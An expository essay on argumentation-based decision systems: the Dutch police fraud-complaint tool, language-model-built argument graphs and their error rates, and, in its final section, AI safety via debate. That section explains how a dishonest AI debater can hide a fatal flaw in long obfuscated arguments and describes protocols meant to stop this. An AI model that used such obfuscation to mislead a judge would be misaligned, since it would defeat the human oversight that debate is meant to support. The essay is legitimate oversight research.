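The Dutch police receive 40,000 complaints a year from people who paid for something online and never got it, according to the slides *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Borg and Bex, 2020). The old web form let people leave out important facts, such as whether they had paid, so analysts had to contact them again. In September 2019, the police added a system that asks for the missing facts while the person is still filling in the form.

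Odekerken describes how it works:

1. The complainant writes what happened in their own words. The program searches the text for known patterns and extracts basic facts, which the complainant can correct.
2. The program builds arguments for and against each possible outcome, such as accepting the complaint or treating it as a civil matter.
3. It checks whether any further answer could change the verdict on an outcome.
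4. If so, it works out which questions are still relevant and asks the one with the highest priority. Then it returns to step 2.
5. Once every outcome is stable, it stops and gives its advice.

The system has 43 rules, seven possible outcomes and 15 facts it can ask about. Each fact can be true, false or unknown, which gives 3¹⁵, or about 14.3 million, combinations. Many are contradictory. For example, someone who never ordered a package cannot have received a fake proof of delivery for it. Excluding the contradictory combinations leaves about 5.4 million.

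Checking every combination after each answer would be slow, so the police use a faster approximate method. *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Bex and colleagues, 2022) shows that this method is sound, meaning that any verdict it reports as stable really is stable. It can miss stability, so questioning may continue when it could have stopped, but for a test of this kind that is better than stopping too early. In a simulation with 160,000 sets of answers, a check took 1.7 milliseconds on average.

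By the time of the thesis, people had used the system more than 300,000 times. They rated it 4.3 out of 5 on average in a poll shown right after use. Analysts also assess the complaints that people submit, usually without relying on the system's advice, and agree with that advice in about 85% of cases. This is encouraging, but the figure excludes people who followed advice not to file a complaint, so it doesn't account for any wrong advice they received.

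*Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, an official description in the Dutch Algorithm Register that was last changed in November 2025, lists the system as still in use. The system stops asking questions once its verdict is stable, but complainants can ignore its advice, and the police process every complaint regardless of what the system concluded.

The developers had also tried predicting the right advice directly with machine learning. The results were poor, partly because the predictions didn't account for information missing from the initial complaint. Stability takes that missing information into account, and it doesn't need a large set of correctly labelled complaints, which the police did not have.

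### Counting the ways to defeat an argument

Stability gives a yes or no answer, but Prakken's 2024 account of dialectical strength can compare two accepted arguments that are both still open to attack.

The account starts with a universal framework, which contains all the arguments and attacks that could come up. The current graph is part of this framework, and an expansion adds more of the framework to the graph. Some expansions may be forbidden, for example because a judge has ruled certain evidence inadmissible.

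Two players then take turns. The opponent expands the graph to worsen R's verdict, and the proponent expands it again to restore the verdict. A player loses if they have no legal reply or if the other player makes the last move before an agreed limit. A defeat point is a smallest set of weak spots that the opponent can attack in the first move of a winning strategy. Of two arguments, the one with the better current verdict is stronger. If their verdicts are equally good, the one with fewer defeat points is stronger.

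Suppose that Y1, Y2 and Y3 are the only possible additions to the bridge graph, that a player may add one at a time, and that each argument has a single weak spot. If the opponent has one move and the proponent is not allowed to reply, R has two defeat points, D2 and A2. If the proponent gets one reply, only A2 remains, because the proponent can answer Y1 with Y3 but cannot answer Y2. This is another reason to check the certificate first.

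An argument usually has several weak spots. When R is written out in ASPIC+, it has two premises and two defeasible steps. An objector can attack each premise, and the conclusion or the inference at each step, so R has six weak spots, not counting those in the replies.

An argument may therefore be stronger for having already been attacked. If someone has raised the only possible objection to a recommendation and received an answer that cannot be attacked, the recommendation has no defeat points, while one that nobody has objected to yet may have several. An adviser who reports that no one has objected to the advice has said very little about how well it would hold up.

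The count can also mislead. Suppose D2 has two weak spots, either of which lets an opponent defeat it, and the adviser adds Y3, which also has two. The opponent must now defeat both replies before D1 can recover, but has four pairs of weak spots to choose from. Under Prakken's definition, the number of defeat points in this part of the graph rises from two to four, although R has become safer. Prakken offers the definition as a start to the discussion, and this case suggests also counting how many separate attacks each defeat point requires.

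### Which arguments explain a verdict

When R passes, the owner may want to know which replies were responsible. The but-for test checks this by changing one argument's verdict and seeing whether R's verdict changes too. *Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) shows that this test can give the wrong answer when there is a backup.

Their main example is easy to adapt to the bridge. Suppose the adviser has a second reply to D1, that the gauge's factory calibration is still valid (D6). D2 attacks D6, because yesterday's recalibration replaced the factory settings. In this graph, D2 is accepted, D6 and D1 are rejected, and R is accepted.

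Suppose D2 had been rejected. D6 would then be accepted and would defeat D1 in D2's place, so R would still be accepted. The but-for test therefore implies that D2 did not contribute to R's acceptance, even though D2 is the only accepted argument that attacks D1.

Liu and colleagues solve this by holding some arguments at their actual verdicts during the test. If D6 stays rejected and D2 is changed to rejected, D1 becomes accepted and R fails, so D2 counts as a cause. Their method can also change several arguments at once. This is necessary when D2 and Y3 both defeat D1, since changing either one alone makes no difference.

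Both tests are useful, but for different purposes. A written explanation of the closure should cite D2, because the defence currently depends on it. The but-for test is the right one for deciding what to check next. With D6 in reserve, losing D2 would not endanger R, so the owner can spend the time on the certificate.

### Objections that nobody can formulate

The owner could not have learned about N, the engineer's point about the strain limit, from any of these methods unless somebody had already listed it, because they test stability only against what is on a list. An incomplete framework needs a set of uncertain arguments, the police system needs its 15 facts, and Prakken argues that any model of expansions has to fix a universal background, since otherwise we cannot say which expansions are possible.

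One reason analysts disagree with the police system's advice is that they decide later, when more is known. For example, the police may have investigated a web shop after other complaints and found it fraudulent. The complainant could not have supplied that finding, so the system's advice could be stable and still be overturned.

The rules can change as well. In one of Odekerken's examples, a woman who never received her order turns out not to have paid for it. Under the original rules, she cannot be a victim of fraud, so there is no reason to ask her anything else. The police later extended the rules to cover attempted fraud, where the victim notices the deception in time and doesn't pay, so a complaint like hers may now be valid.

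If we represent unraised objections by a catch-all uncertain argument, "there is a good objection to R that nobody has thought of", R can never be stably accepted. The catch-all attacks R in half of the completions, and no investigation can establish that it is absent. The same problem would arise for every other recommendation.

A better approach is to estimate how many objections the list is missing. Two reviewers can independently list possible objections. If the first finds ten, the second finds eight, and four are on both lists, the second reviewer found 40% of the first one's objections. If the second reviewer's eight are also about 40% of all objections, there are about 20 in total. The two lists contain 14 between them, so about six are missing. This is probably an underestimate, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things. It helps to choose reviewers with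 different backgrounds, such as a structural engineer and a lorry driver, or to add an opponent trained to find objections. Even then, the lists will not include any objection that no reviewer has the concepts to state.

### When to stop searching

There are two searches to stop, one for answers to the listed questions and one for new objections to list.

The search for answers should stop once R's verdict is stable. Until then, only relevant checks are worth making, and a check that could settle the verdict alone should normally come first. The owner can stop earlier if the remaining checks would cost more than a wrong decision. A call to the certifying body may be enough for a closure that the owner can lift next week, but a recommendation to demolish the bridge should not go ahead while any relevant check remains.

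The search for new objections should concentrate on the arguments whose defeat would change the verdict, which in the original graph are R, D2, P2 and A2. The search has no natural end, so the owner should decide in advance when to stop. A reasonable rule is to stop when a new reviewer, with a different background from the earlier ones, adds nothing that would change R's verdict in any completion. For irreversible decisions, the owner should wait for at least two such reviewers in a row. It is a good sign if reviewers who worked independently only repeat objections already on the list.

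If the search is likely to be long, the owner should close the bridge to lorries for a short time and investigate during the closure.

The owner should keep the list of possible objections with the verdict, along with the events that would require rerunning the test. For R, these events include a new entry in the maintenance log for gauge 4, any change to the system's certificate and a new edition of the bridge code. Whoever is responsible for the bridge can then rerun the test when one happens, without remembering why R passed.

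## Using language models to build and evaluate the graph

Writing out the arguments and drawing the attacks between them takes time, especially when the material is hundreds of pages of inspection reports. A language model can do much of this work in minutes. In several recent systems, a model writes or extracts the arguments, and an ordinary program then calculates which arguments survive the attacks.

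### Four stages, each with its own errors

Han and colleagues describe four stages that these systems share. For each stage, the table gives an example of what could go wrong at the bridge.

| Stage | What happens | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | A model writes or extracts the arguments and decides how they are related. | It overlooks the rule about two inspections, so P1 is missing. |
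| Assessment | A model scores the arguments or ranks the ones that conflict. | It gives P2 a high score because the reply sounds confident, although nobody has read the clause. |
| Semantics | A program calculates verdicts or final strengths. | The arithmetic is correct, but the formula lets a second strain reading outweigh a legal condition. |
| Decision | A fixed rule or a model turns the result into advice. | A model receives the verdict "undecided" and recommends the closure anyway. |

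Later stages don't correct errors made in earlier ones. If P1 is left out of the graph, R passes even if the emergency clause doesn't apply. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which models preparing argumentative essays did well on the separate tasks but worse when each task had to build on the output of the previous one.

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known system, ArgLLM, which is designed to check whether claims are true. It prompts a model for one argument in favour of a claim and one against. A separate prompt has the model rate, from 0% to 100%, its confidence that each argument makes a compelling case. DF-QuAD combines these scores into a final strength for the claim, which counts as true if that strength is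 above 0.5. In a deeper version, each of the two arguments has one supporting and one attacking argument of its own, making seven arguments including the claim.

One example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The argument in favour scored 0.85 and the one against 0.70, and the claim's final score was 0.75. The same model had classified the claim as false when prompted directly.

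Two other systems start from documents instead of the model's memory. ArgRAG retrieves passages, has a model mark which of them support or attack the claim and each other, and calculates the claim's strength. ArgCheck collects evidence, ranks the sources by priority and computes the grounded extension. It then gives the accepted evidence to a model, which makes the final judgement.

Systems also differ in how they assess arguments. In *ART* (2026), a judge model compares the arguments under a claim two at a time, in a tournament. This may be easier than giving each argument a numerical score.

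### What one wrong arrow does

Leaving aside self-attacks, the seven arguments of the bridge graph form 42 ordered pairs. For each pair, the model has to decide whether the first argument attacks the second. If it is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets the whole graph right is:

0.99⁴² ≈ 0.66

With 20 arguments there are 380 pairs, and the chance of getting them all right falls to about 2%. To get all 42 pairs right 95% of the time, the model would need to be about 99.9% accurate on each.

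Many of these errors are harmless. The table sorts the 42 possible single mistakes by their effect on R under grounded semantics.

| Mistake | Number of cases | Verdict on R |
|---|---|---|
| leaving out an objection's attack on R | 3 | accepted |
| leaving out a reply's attack on its objection | 3 | rejected |
| adding an attack from a reply to R | 3 | rejected |
| adding an attack from one reply to another | 6 | rejected |
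| adding an attack on a reply, from R or from the objection it answers | 6 | undecided |
| adding an attack on a reply, from a different objection | 6 | accepted |
| adding another attack on an objection | 15 | accepted |

Only 18 of the 42 mistakes change the verdict, so at 99% accuracy per pair, the verdict on R is right about 84% of the time. Someone with little time to check a model-drawn graph should start with those 18 pairs.

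Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that misreads the emergency clause will probably get several of P2's arrows wrong, and running the same model again may repeat the mistake. A second model, or a person who hasn't seen the first graph, is a better check.

Accuracy per pair can also make a bad system look good. Since 36 of the 42 pairs have no arrow, a program that never draws one is right 86% of the time. With no arrows, though, it accepts R along with every objection to R. Researchers therefore often use the F1 score, which combines the share of drawn arrows that are correct with the share of correct arrows that were drawn.

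In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) measured this for four models. They removed all the arrows from the graphs of 19 short debates from an online collection and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, then asked the models to put them back. Models told to reason step by step averaged an F1 score of 0.31 on the short debates and 0.36 on the play. Adding three worked examples raised the scores to 0.71 and 0.56. At 0.71, a model that drew six arrows on the bridge graph would get about four right.

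These models date from 2024, so current ones probably do better. Some of the "correct" arrows are also doubtful, because the debates come from the same benchmark that labels a claim about coca and health as an attack on a claim about coca and energy. But worked examples help a lot and take little effort to provide. The owner could give the model the finished graph of an earlier dispute before asking it to draw a new one.

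### Asking the model for the verdict

A model could also skip the graph and judge the arguments directly. Sanayei and colleagues tested this by having the models rank the arguments in each debate from strongest to weakest. They correlated these rankings with those of DF-QuAD's predecessor, QuAD, which had access to the arrows. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

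A plain prompt gave an average correlation of 0.11 on both collections. The best method, which used worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, reached 0.46 on the short debates and 0.35 on the play, and longer debates were harder.

Some of the disagreement may reflect well on the models. The researchers gave every argument the same base score, so QuAD's ranking depended only on the arrows. A model that ranked an argument near the bottom because it was silly could score lower as a result.

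The effect of the order of the remarks is harder to excuse. When the researchers shuffled the remarks without changing the relations between them, one model's correlation on the short debates fell from 0.45 to 0.34, even with its best instructions. QuAD gives the same result in any order. The shuffled debates were probably less natural to read, but the order in which people spoke shouldn't change the verdict on the bridge.

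In a later experiment, Han and colleagues gave a language model the complete graph of each debate, including arguments, relations and scores. The model predicted the outcome correctly 75.07% of the time, compared with 78.41% for DF-QuAD on the same graphs. Once a graph exists, there is little reason to use a language model for the calculation, since a program is faster and always gives the same answer for the same graph.

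### Predicting who wins a debate

This experiment was part of the broadest comparison so far between argument-based systems and direct answers. The 2,186 debate questions came from six collections, including US Supreme Court cases, Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles, and online debates. Each question contained a discussion with its outcome removed and a proposed outcome, for example that the petitioner won. The system had to say whether the proposed outcome was true.

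| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, one level of arguments | 65.69% |
| ArgLLM, two levels | 64.64% |
| language model, asked directly | 74.38% |
| decision model, asked directly | 76.99% |
| Qnt-Arg, one level | 78.32% |
| Qnt-Arg, two levels | 78.41% |

Qnt-Arg, the researchers' own method, writes arguments from the participants' points of view, whereas ArgLLM generates a supporting and an attacking argument regardless of what anyone said. Qnt-Arg scores an argument's soundness separately from its bearing on its target. Its base score for the proposed outcome is the direct answer of a decision model, which returns a probability for each of several fixed answers instead of writing text.

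That last feature accounts for much of the result. With a neutral base score of 0.5 instead, Qnt-Arg's accuracy fell to 74.75%, about the same as asking the language model directly. Combining the two separate scores into one as well lowered it to 72.37%. ArgLLM also used a base score of 0.5 in this comparison, which put it at a disadvantage. In Freedman and colleagues' own tests, GPT-4o judged 74% of medical claims correctly with a neutral base score and one level of arguments. Letting it estimate the base score raised this to 83%, slightly below its 85% when asked directly.

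The arguments improved on the decision model's own answers by only 1.42 percentage points. They helped most when the model was unsure. When it was at least 80% confident, they corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33. An owner using such a system should therefore be wary of letting the graph overturn a confident direct answer until someone has reviewed the arguments that led to the change.

The approach may suit other tasks better. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, combined graphs from two or three AI agents to forecast events and found that this can improve accuracy, especially with three agents.

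### When the evidence does not conflict

For fact-checking, Han and colleagues built a second method, Qlt-Arg, whose last two stages resemble ArgCheck's. It treats each retrieved passage as one argument. A model marks the pairs that contradict each other, and a decision model scores each passage's credibility. In each contradicting pair, an arrow runs from the more credible passage to the less credible one. A program computes the grounded extension, and a language model then answers the question using the passages, their scores and the list of accepted passages.

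One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article below it said that the man had torn his oesophagus by vomiting. A model given only the passages answered yes. In Qlt-Arg, the article scored 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the article defeated the headline and the same model correctly answered no.

Most questions had no such conflict. With ten passages per question, the grounded extension contained every passage for 73%, 82% and 94% of questions in the three collections. In those cases, the calculation did not distinguish between the passages. Dung's rules can only reject an argument if something attacks it, and many search results agree with each other or discuss different points.

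Qlt-Arg also draws no arrow when two contradictory passages have equal scores, so it can accept both. Under the usual rule for defeat, each would defeat the other and both would be undecided, which describes a tie more accurately.

The calculation was more useful when it rejected something. On one collection, Qlt-Arg beat a decision model that read the same passages by 8.54 points when the grounded extension left out at least one passage, and by 2.47 points when it left out none. On the same collection, giving the final model only the verdicts, as a bare list of accepted evidence, lowered its accuracy from 78.23% to 76.72%. Giving it both the verdicts and credibility scores raised its accuracy to 80.33%.

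ArgRAG did worse than a language model that simply read the retrieved passages in all six settings tested. In the worst case, ArgRAG scored 62.31% and the language model scored 78.00%.

When such a system passes a recommendation, the owner should ask how many objections it defeated.

### Correcting more than one case

ArgLLM builds a new graph for each claim, so a mistake can return after someone corrects it. Dejl and colleagues designed ArgEval to avoid this by building a general graph for each option in advance. They tested it on treatment advice for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

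1. A model reads clinical guidelines and lists the possible treatments. For each one, it writes arguments for and against, gives them base scores, and states which patients each argument applies to.
2. For a particular patient, a model extracts facts such as age and the location of the tumour. A program removes the arguments that don't apply and calculates each treatment's strength with DF-QuAD.

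Some versions guide the first step with three critical questions, which the researchers wrote with a medical expert. Is the patient free of anything that rules the treatment out? Do the guidelines show a net benefit for this patient? Is there no incompatible alternative with a better balance of benefit and risk? These questions serve the same purpose as Walton's questions about expert opinion.

The test paired 360 invented patients with nine treatments and labeled each of the 3,240 pairs "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended". The best of 16 ArgEval configurations matched 88.2% of the labels, compared with 87.8% for the better of two plain models, a difference of 14 labels. The scoring was also lenient, because any strength between 0.25 and 0.75 counted as a match for two of the three labels.

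The other configurations varied widely, and the worst matched only 0.443 of the labels. The critical questions had no consistent effect. For one model, they raised the match rate from 0.69 to 0.80 when the graphs had one level of arguments, but lowered it from 0.85 to 0.70 when the graphs had two. Anyone who wants to use ArgEval for a different kind of decision would need labelled cases to find out which configuration works. Its clearer advantage is that it generated less than half as much text as the plain models.

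The researchers also tried correcting a version that had matched 80.1% of the labels. For one patient, it had ranked two unsuitable treatments, an intensive course of radiotherapy and surgery, above a suitable drug. For radiotherapy, arguments about the patient's good general condition outweighed arguments about age, so the researchers adjusted the base scores slightly. For surgery, the graph already contained the right objection, but the model that extracted the facts had not detected that it applied to a tumour in the thalamus. The researchers fixed this by writing clearer descriptions of two of the facts to be extracted.

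Dejl and colleagues made these changes by looking at a single patient, but the changes raised the match rate over all the labels to 0.878. They call this global contestability because a correction in one case improves the advice in others.

A bad correction would spread the same way. Suppose a county used general graphs for all its bridges, and an official raised the score of "the emergency clause waives the second inspection" to get one closure approved. The advice on every other bridge with a missing inspection would change too. A correction to a general graph therefore needs the same scrutiny as a change to the bridge code, including a test on past cases.

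### Recording the status of scientific claims

LARA, the language proposed in *Beyond Natural Language*, gives each scientific claim one of four statuses. A claim is justified if a complete argument for it is accepted, contested if none is accepted but at least one is undecided, defeated if all are rejected, and a gap if there is no complete argument for it.

The main example is a claim that a new method improves accuracy, based on one experiment. The rules require answers to three critical questions, about random assignment, sample size and whether the effect holds for other data. In the first version, the third question has no answer, so the argument is incomplete and the claim is a gap. In the second, someone answers it but also cites an earlier experiment in which the effect disappeared when the data changed. This undercuts the argument, so the claim is defeated. The claim that the new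 method scored higher than the old one (0.74 against 0.71) stays justified in both versions.

Separating "gap" from "defeated" would help the owner decide what to do next, because the adviser has work to finish if R is a gap, whereas someone has to answer an objection if R is defeated.

LARA also rejects a record in which two complete arguments contradict each other but no attack between them has been declared. This would catch some of the arrows a model leaves out, but only for contradictions that the rules list in advance. Someone still has to check that the measurements are accurate and that each formal statement means the same as the sentence it stands for. If the maintenance log lists "gauge 2" and a model records "gauge 4", the record can still pass every check LARA makes.

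### Contesting the advice

Supporters of these systems value them for making decisions easier to contest, as well as for accuracy. Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires safeguards for people subject to certain automated decisions, including the right to contest the decision. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, argue that contesting a decision requires an explanation, grounds for the objection, a way for the two sides to interact, and a system that can correct itself.

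One example is a person whose loan application fails because of career breaks. If the bank reveals only that the breaks counted against the applicant, the applicant can explain those particular breaks. If the bank reveals its rule that anyone with a career break lacks continuous employment and so gets no loan, the applicant can also object that the rule is unfair to people who took parental leave.

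An argument graph can show the reasoning at this level of detail, and people can edit the graph. Vasileiou and colleagues describe a system that recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition and the drug treats that condition. When a physician adds the argument that this patient cannot safely take the drug, the system recalculates its advice. Each argument also links to its source text, so the physician can check whether the model made the argument up.

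Freedman and colleagues prove that in ArgLLM, adding an argument on the claim's side, or raising the base score of one already there, cannot lower the claim's final strength, and doing either on the other side cannot increase it. Users have no such guarantee when they tell a chatbot that it has made a mistake. In one example, ArgLLM wrongly labelled a claim false because of an objection with a score of 0.9. A user who noticed the fallacy in the objection could correct the label by lowering that score to 0.5.

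The guarantee covers the direction of an edit's effect, whether or not the edit is right. An adviser can still raise P2's score just enough for R to pass, even if the clause doesn't apply. An edit may also have no effect. If D1 were at full strength under DF-QuAD, R would stay at 0 however good the other replies were. A contestable system therefore needs a record of who changed what and why, and someone other than the adviser should approve the changes.

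Users who check the graph also need to be able to find its mistakes. Vasileiou and colleagues list as open questions whether users can do this and whether checking the graph takes longer than doing the work without it. In Polberg and Hunter's experiment on flu vaccine dialogues, most participants missed at least some of the intended attacks in a short conversation, which is some reason for concern.

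### Whether the graph explains the advice

Freedman and colleagues say that ArgLLM's graphs faithfully explain its decisions, and Dejl and colleagues say the same of ArgEval's graphs. Leofante and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it reflects the true reasoning of the model it explains.

The claim is correct for the calculation. If R ends at 0.45, the arrows and base scores fully explain why, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic. By contrast, a model's final answer may not follow from its written reasoning.

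But the calculation is only one of the four stages. The graph doesn't show why the model wrote these arguments and not others, or why it gave P2 a score of 0.5 instead of 0.7. The score might reflect the wording of the clause, similar clauses in the model's training data, or an answer the model would have given anyway.

The calculation may return a conclusion that the model had reached before there was a graph. *MArgE* (2025), a system that combines arguments from several models, includes a prompt instructing a model to consider whether a claim is true before writing any arguments. Under this prompt, a model that judges the claim more likely to be true should write mostly arguments that agree with it. The same problem is easier to see in Qnt-Arg, because its starting score is a direct answer given without any argument.

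ArgEval is less exposed to this because the model sets the base scores before it is given any details about the patient, so it cannot adjust them to reach a particular answer for that patient. It could still misread those details, and the base scores also have no explanation.

The owner can test whether a score depends on the evidence cited for it by removing that evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) found that fact-checking models can give the same verdict after the supporting evidence is removed, and proposes training them to abstain in such cases. At the bridge, the owner could delete the recalibration from the maintenance log and run the system again. If D2 still appears with the same score, the score didn't depend on that log entry. The owner can also check whether the score changes when it shouldn't, by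 reordering the objections or changing an irrelevant detail such as the contractor's name.

Where an argument came from matters less if people can check it themselves. The owner can read the emergency clause and decide whether P2 is right, regardless of why the model cited it. The owner can't check a base score this way because it is only a number. If P2's score decides the verdict, the owner should ask what supports the score and add the answer to the graph as an argument. If there is no answer, someone who has read the clause should set the score instead.

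## Using AI debate to find the counterarguments

A single model that draws the whole graph must produce both the objections and the replies, and it may not search very hard for objections to its own advice. AI debate splits the work between two AI systems that argue against each other before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the original proposal as a way to get advice safely from very capable AI. Debate resembles the discussion game for the grounded extension, so that game is a useful standard for judging how much a debate can establish about R.

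### The grounded game as a proof

In that game, the players take turns attacking each other's latest argument, the proponent may not repeat an argument, and a player with no legal move loses. In Prakken's version, the proponent also may not use an answer that the opponent's latest argument attacks back. On the original bridge graph, the proponent wins whichever objection the opponent chooses. If A2 were missing, the proponent would still win against D1 and P1, but the opponent could win by choosing A1. An opponent who chose at random would miss A1 two times out of three, and R would then appear to have survived.

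The test is therefore whether the proponent has a winning strategy, a plan that wins whatever the opponent does. Prakken sketches a proof that such a strategy exists exactly when the argument is in the grounded extension. Every line in a winning strategy ends with an argument that has no attackers, so the first application of the characteristic function F accepts it. These final arguments defend the proponent's earlier ones, so later applications of F accept those too, and so on back to R. Conversely, if F accepts R at some stage, the arguments it accepted earlier include an answer to every attack on R. Attacks on those answers are answered in the same way, so the proponent always has a reply.

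If the proponent loses the game, R is not in the grounded extension, but it may be undecided rather than rejected. This happens in the two-way version, where P2 and P3 attack each other.

### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most useful true information. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

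"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AIs debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If each statement attacks the one before, Bob's reply stands and defeats the passport objection. By ordinary reinstatement, Bali is then accepted and Alaska is rejected.

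The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, two systems that have learned to play well should both tell the truth. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

To see how far debate could extend a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time. Alice wins a debate about question q if:

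∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ after which she can answer whatever Bob says, turn after turn, until H accepts her case. A winning strategy in the grounded game has the same form, since it includes a reply to every objection. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

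Counting primes shows how a weak judge can manage this. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below about a million, and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

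The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally and puts no limit on their computing power. Bob must always know which half contains the error.

### One line out of 81

If four moves follow R, two by each side, with three possible replies at each move, the full dispute has 3⁴ = 81 lines. A debate plays only one of these lines. A winning strategy for the proponent has to cover 3² = 9 of them, since it needs only one reply at each of the proponent's own turns.

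Irving and colleagues argue that one line of debate can be evidence about all the others, just as a single game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening move was better. This works only if the critic chooses the most damaging objection available. If the critic is weak, R may win only because the critic chose D1 when it should have chosen A1.

| | Grounded game | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
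| Possible moves | arguments on the graph | any short statement |
| Test of a reply | an arrow on the graph | the judge's opinion |
| Lines covered | every line the opponent could choose | one |
| End | a player has no legal move | a debater gives up or the turns run out |
| Meaning of a win for R | R is in the grounded extension | the judge preferred R's defender |

A turn limit can also change the result. In the one-way version of the bridge graph, where P3 attacks P2 but P2 doesn't attack back, a debate could run R, P1, P2, P3. If it stops after three statements, R seems to have survived, but P3 would have defeated it. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who successfully argues that the question would take too long to resolve. For the bridge's owner, a debate that ended this way would be closer to "undecided" than to a win for either side.

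The judge can also make mistakes. People tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Drawing the arrows on a graph takes judgement too, but other people can check each arrow separately. A verdict on a whole transcript is harder to check because it doesn't show which reply convinced the judge.

A debater needs to find a flaw in only one of the other side's arguments, just as a single accepted objection is enough to reject R in Dung's framework. Irving and colleagues warn that judges may find this unintuitive and still favour a debater who made one moving point and one misleading one.

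### What the argumentation literature proposes

Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* generalises argument games, such as the grounded game, to dialogues. The participants build the argument graph as they talk, drawing on their own beliefs and on what the others have said. They can also ask why a claim is true, which counts as an attack until somebody supplies a reason.

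A claim that wins such a dialogue is also acceptable in the resulting graph if the participants play "logically perfectly". This means they make every argument that the rules allow and that anyone could build from the statements made so far. AI debate drops this condition by design to keep debates short, so it depends on skilled debaters to choose the line of argument that matters.

Modgil wants people and AI systems to reason together about ethical questions so that human values can influence the AI's decisions. In *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) recommend replacing the traditional focus on persuasion with joint inquiry. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) discusses Dung's framework as background to debates between language models.

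Treating an AI debate as one line of play in the grounded game goes beyond these proposals. It is an analogy, not a theorem, because a judge doesn't have to decide by the framework's attack relation.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges. They found ways to deal with several dishonest tactics, such as making an ambiguous statement and later claiming whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy for this was to let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which has no information about what came later.

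They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments built so that even a debater who knows the conclusion is false can't find the fatal flaw. One illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes nobody knows. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. A quick test proves that it does have prime factors, so one of the claims must be false. But the honest debater might have to factor the number to say which.

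The same thing could happen at the bridge. Suppose a consultant argues that lorries can cross safely and supports this with 1,000 calculations, one for each part of the structure. A load test indicates that one calculation is wrong, but nobody knows which. If the debate has to narrow to a single calculation, a critic who guesses will find the error one time in 1,000. The other 999 times, the judge checks a correct calculation and the consultant wins.

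A rule that awards the win to any debater whose opponent can't find a flaw would also help honest debaters with long arguments, so judges can't simply reverse the rule. Barnes and Christiano point out that long honest and dishonest arguments look almost identical to a judge, because checked steps are always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

Dung's framework avoids part of this problem. If the step from the calculations to "lorries can safely cross" is defeasible, the load test can rebut that conclusion even if nobody has found the bad calculation. Someone must still decide whether the test is better evidence than the calculations. If nobody can, the two arguments attack each other and both are undecided.

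### Two protocols that limit obfuscation

One response is to stop narrowing the debate down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a protocol in which an honest debater with limited computing power can win, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the narrowing and change what the critic has to do:

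1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how probable it is that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, until a human judge can check one directly.

Alice earns points only if she correctly says whether Bob's probabilities are too high or too low, and she earns more for larger errors. In the bridge example, Bob can say that exactly one calculation is wrong and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Whichever calculation Alice picks is very probably correct, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 0.001 and she earns almost nothing. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, because Alice has to find a mistake in his probabilities.

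The drawback is that Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument that needs all 1,000 calculations to be right. An honest Alice is therefore sure of winning only if her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if:

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong

If every calculation has to be right, ρ is 1,000, because each can have just a 0.1% chance of being wrong even when it is certain that one of them is wrong. Honest arguments of this kind may lose, while dishonest ones lose on average whether or not they are stable, so the protocol errs towards rejecting good arguments. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

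Bob also needs a lot of computing power if Alice uses many subclaims at once. With q subclaims, his work includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion when q is 10.

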